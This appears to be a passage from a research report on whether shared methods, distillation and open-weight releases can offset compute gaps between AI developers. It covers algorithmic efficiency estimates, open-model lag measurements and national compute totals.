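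From March to October, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but only 35% of requests to launch them and 25% of requests to write code for running models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and often need close supervision.

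People still supplied most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian summary of OpenAI's findings. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of the main ideas. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

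Agents' uneven abilities limit the speedup. If agents did half of a project instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, the project would finish only twice as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this shortage of human labor as one possible bottleneck, alongside shortages of compute for experiments, for running agents and for training. Duplicated work can also slow progress. In the model used by *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress when researchers repeat one another's work. That model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments stops progress, though the paper acknowledges that such compute could be a strong complement to labor.

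OpenAI's reports suggest that compute will matter more as agents improve. OpenAI called compute a limit on progress that "may become more important over time" as other bottlenecks shrink, and agents that design experiments faster also use up chips faster. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's chip supply had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

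The most optimistic evidence about agents comes from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes a 2026 investigation there by METR, an outside evaluator. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research and found no bottleneck that would prevent more. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's compute was also growing quickly. The company reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as in all of 2025, so it is hard to tell how much its agents would have sped up research without the extra chips.

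## Can ideas shared among many developers make up for less compute?

Developers can also cooperate without connecting their chips. When one group publishes a method, a dataset or a finished model, other groups can skip some of the experiments behind it. For example, Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 by training Alibaba's weights with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek, without paying to develop either.

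The best argument for sharing ideas is that developers can split the cost of research, which can be much higher than the cost of final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on compute for other research as for its final training runs. Ten groups that each had a tenth of that research budget could together run as many experiments as OpenAI, and if they published everything, each would have all the results. Each would still have to pay for a final run, but that is the smaller expense, and a group that starts from someone else's weights can avoid most of it.

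In practice, developers share much less than this. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release open weights, while the open-source examples are mostly nonprofits and community projects, such as EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Marin. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases in 2026, none of which included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. Without that recipe, other developers can adapt a model but can't learn exactly how to make a better one.

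To make up for less compute, shared ideas also have to help small developers more than large ones. Large companies read the same papers and can download the same weights. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out, if a technique helps both groups equally, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold.

### How much compute better methods save

A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, f. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of prediction error, the new one needs C/f, so a gain of 3 means that the new method needs a third of the compute.

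Researchers can estimate the total gain from better methods by studying historical models. They calculate how much the models should have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest of the improvement to methods, much as economists estimate productivity growth. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.8-fold a year. At face value, this means a developer short of chips could use methods discovered by others to do the work of a cluster thousands of times larger.

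Estimates like this are uncertain because compute and methods improved at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. A later analysis by Whitfill suggests that correcting for this could cut the estimate about tenfold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the figure by experiment. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the individual gains gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9 because their effects partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

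### Why the gains depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the size of the training runs. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which was standard before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

This happens when the errors of the two methods fall at different rates. Suppose that the old method's reducible error is a × C^(−p) and the new method's is b × C^(−q). Setting the errors equal gives:

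f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, C drops out and every developer gets the same gain. If the new method's error falls faster, so that q is larger than p, the gain grows with compute. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers' compute grows 4.1-fold. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to compute to the power 0.35, so a developer with ten times the compute gets about 2.2 times the gain. A tenfold gap between two developers becomes more than a twentyfold gap, measured in the older method's compute, once both adopt the new method.

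Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, they arrived at this breakdown:

| Source of improvement | Gain at 2023 compute levels |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Dividing compute better between model size and text (Chinchilla) | 3.7 |
| All the improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,400 |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of Ho and colleagues. For a tiny run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

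The finding counts against the coordination claim, but its exact numbers are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. By the Chinchilla rule, a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would train a model with about 10 billion, roughly 350 times as many, and a small error in the slope of either curve grows when extrapolated that far. The team also found little published work on how to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues had tested whether the slopes changed over time and found the effect negligible, but they fitted noisy historical data rather than running a controlled comparison. The direct comparison is probably the better guide to whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but nobody knows how much it grows.

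Gundlach and colleagues also warn that scale-dependent ideas may look modest in small tests, so researchers without large clusters could miss them. But their main example, the transformer, was easy to spot because it was already far ahead of the LSTM in models that a university could afford to train.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a different explanation that is more hopeful for small developers. Companies whose compute was growing quickly had strong reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If they had been short of chips, they might have found more methods that suit small runs. DeepSeek gives this some support, since it developed several ways to save compute while short of chips.

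Better data is the most promising thing to share. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study by Li and others, which introduced a web dataset called DCLM. Training on DCLM reportedly takes a tenth of the compute needed with earlier datasets to get the same result, in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. Small developers can afford runs of that size. But the most capable open-weight models appear to be released without their training data, according to a count by Mozilla.

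### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models are the best available test of what followers can do with less compute. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each open model trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests on a scale that stays the same over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

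These figures depend on when they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

Other researchers get different answers because they test different things. Epoch AI used its own combined index, and Mozilla used estimates of the longest task a model can complete half the time. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks, some public and some private. Three groups looked only at hacking skill: Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; the UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; and the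 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose estimate appears in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Measure | What it captures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Average ability across many benchmarks | 4 months (early 2026) |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks that a model can complete | 4.4 months |
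| Public benchmarks | Skill on questions that developers can study | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | Skill on questions that developers cannot see | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | Hacking skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| NIST | Hacking skill of GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |

The gap was twice or nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones, which suggests that some of the apparent catching up comes from training for the tests. Developers can train on public questions, or on similar ones, so their models may do better on those tests than in ordinary use.

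Even within cybersecurity, the gap seems much smaller on short tasks than on long ones. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's own Mythos model. In longer simulated attacks run by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

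The measures also disagree on whether the gap is closing. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. Epoch's general index shows the lag growing slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026. AISI found a narrower gap in cybersecurity than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025.

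If the frontier speeds up, the gap in ability can also grow even when the lag in months doesn't. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's July model was about six months behind, which was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now."

### What a lag is worth in compute

A developer's lag behind the leader corresponds roughly to a gap in effective compute. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer three months behind would then have about half the leader's effective compute, and one six and a half months behind would have a little under a quarter.

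According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China, which should put American models 13 months ahead. The rough conversion above gives about 12 months. The observed lead was only 6.5 months, so Chinese developers had somehow made up for a factor of about four in compute.

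The institute credits distillation, or training on stronger models' outputs, with closing about half of the expected lead. But that half is just the difference between the 13 months expected and the 6.5 observed. Without separate evidence, the difference could equally include the effects of copied methods, the Chinese companies' own ideas and models tuned to benchmarks. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the same study, calls distillation one of the key factors. The institute also wants Washington to further restrict Chinese access to foreign chips, so it has an interest in how people read the result.

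### Learning from stronger models' outputs

Strictly, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's text, but they can send the teacher many questions, collect the answers, preferably with the reasoning, and train the student to predict that text. The student then learns from thousands of worked examples instead of having to discover good ways of solving problems by trial and error.

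This is cheap. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. Running that much text through a 32-billion-parameter student once takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, a five-thousandth of the estimated compute for R1. DeepSeek's students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, so Alibaba had already paid for their pretraining. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of math problems and one of graduate-level science questions:

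| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition math) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Even the smallest distilled model did well on MATH, but scores on the harder tests fell sharply as the models got smaller. The reduction in pretraining compute therefore depends on the skill. Epoch estimates that the distilled models needed several times less to reach a given GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach a given MATH score.

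Distillation saves less compute across a broad range of abilities. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many tokens, but its developers also made other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation alone. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that training on rivals' outputs narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. That fits the factor of about four in the American and Chinese figures.

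Some trailing developers probably train on the outputs of leading models on a large scale, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and Epoch says MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress comes from distillation, and China's embassy called the accusations unfounded.

Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the best open models, though. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone," according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 somewhat distilled, with its pretraining further behind the frontier than its post-training. One would expect that gap if Moonshot had learned partly from other models' answers,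 which help most in post-training.

### Copying methods and inventing new ones

Followers can also copy a method without seeing its details, sometimes knowing only that a rival has made it work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took ten times as much.

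Copying takes time even when the method is obvious, because the follower still has to train a model. Epoch uses three months as an example of this delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared only 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in post-training during that time, but it must have done most of the work before Fable's release.

Moonshot has also developed methods of its own. It has about 300 employees, and the analyst Dylan Patel says its talent and research make up for a lot of its shortage of compute. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, Moonshot credits two new design features with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. But K2 came out a year earlier, so this is close to the industry's threefold yearly gain, which a company has to roughly match just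 to keep up.

Kimi K3 also needs a lot of compute to run. Artificial Analysis found that it cost an average of $0.94 per task, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it writes so many tokens. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips, so few of the people who are free to build on it can afford to run it.

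Epoch sees no reason to expect developers with little compute to invent faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments, offer higher salaries and copy any published idea. Google and OpenAI developed many of the most important ideas, including transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek's inventions show that a smaller company can contribute, but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

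### How much compute the followers have

The leading followers are not small groups. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* surveyed 13 significant open-weight developers at the end of 2025, and nearly all those it names are companies, including Alibaba, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. One exception is Ai2, a nonprofit, but its models were not as good as the top Chinese ones.

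Chinese companies have far less compute than American companies, but they still have a great deal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, with very wide uncertainty. The Institute for Progress later estimated 4.6 million, including about 1 million that Chinese users access through foreign cloud services.

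The contrast is greater at single sites. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI used satellite images to study a large Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch worked out the site's power from its cooling equipment, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it held about 113,000 Huawei chips. These are equivalent to roughly 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. The site has enough electricity but not enough good chips.

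Seven percent of the largest site's compute is still enough for a very large training run. One estimate is that 70,000 H100-equivalents could match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. At that rate, Horinger could do it in under three months if one developer had the whole site and Huawei's chips trained as efficiently as Nvidia's, though both conditions are doubtful. Even so, a developer with access to a site like this is much closer in scale to xAI than to the pooled training projects.

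New restrictions will help to show how much Chinese developers depend on foreign chips and models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes American curbs in 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies elsewhere in Asia, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases as a result. Anthropic has strengthened its defenses against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, and companies increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. A longer lag would mean that Chinese developers had relied heavily on those chips and outputs. If the lag stayed short, shared methods and the companies' own ideas would deserve more of the credit.

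### Joint projects

BLOOM, a language model from 2022, is a clear example of open collaboration. About a thousand researchers worked on it in a project called BigScience, which the AI company Hugging Face coordinated. They collected text in 46 languages and shared the work of designing, testing and documenting the model. But the French state supplied the compute, and the training ran on 384 Nvidia chips in one public supercomputer, Jean Zay.

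BLOOM also shows how quickly a new idea can change the best way to use compute. It had 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, or roughly two per parameter. A few weeks after its training began, DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, which recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. With that ratio, the same compute could have produced a better model about a third the size.

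Later public and nonprofit projects have used the same arrangement. A Swiss consortium led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing center trained the open model Apertus on Alps, a public supercomputer, and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 13 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B and less than a hundredth of the speculative estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

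Marin and Ai2 also train their models on conventional clusters. None of these projects has produced a frontier model. Their main contribution is to let anyone see how a large model is made, which the stronger open-weight releases do not.

### Do specialized models need frontier resources?

In Fair Observer, Brukhman argues that specialized models for fields such as biology and mathematics take expertise, data and only a moderate amount of compute. Some of the evidence supports this. The academic team that nearly matched AlphaFold 2 had a far smaller budget than a frontier company, and the distillation results show that a small model can learn one kind of math problem almost as well as a much larger one. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reported that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

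There is also business demand for such models, since a company that processes millions of similar documents has little reason to pay for one that can also do physics. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects companies to use open models increasingly for repetitive tasks, which would bring more investment in efficient models for particular fields.

But in research, general models compete with specialized ones. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as often as specialized AI tools like AlphaFold. Biologists use the general models mostly for reading the literature, writing and coding. In mathematics, another of Brukhman's fields, the Navier-Stokes solution came from a frontier company's agents. A specialized tool can be the best choice for a well-defined problem such as predicting a protein's shape,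 but work that involves reading, planning and programming draws on the broad abilities that large training runs improve.

Specialized language models also usually start from a general one, as DeepSeek's distilled models did. Their developers therefore depend on companies that can afford pretraining and are willing to release the results, and that willingness can change. Meta championed open models in 2024 and then moved toward closed ones, while Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba, whose Qwen models were the most downloaded family in the world in late 2025, has recently kept several of its new models closed.
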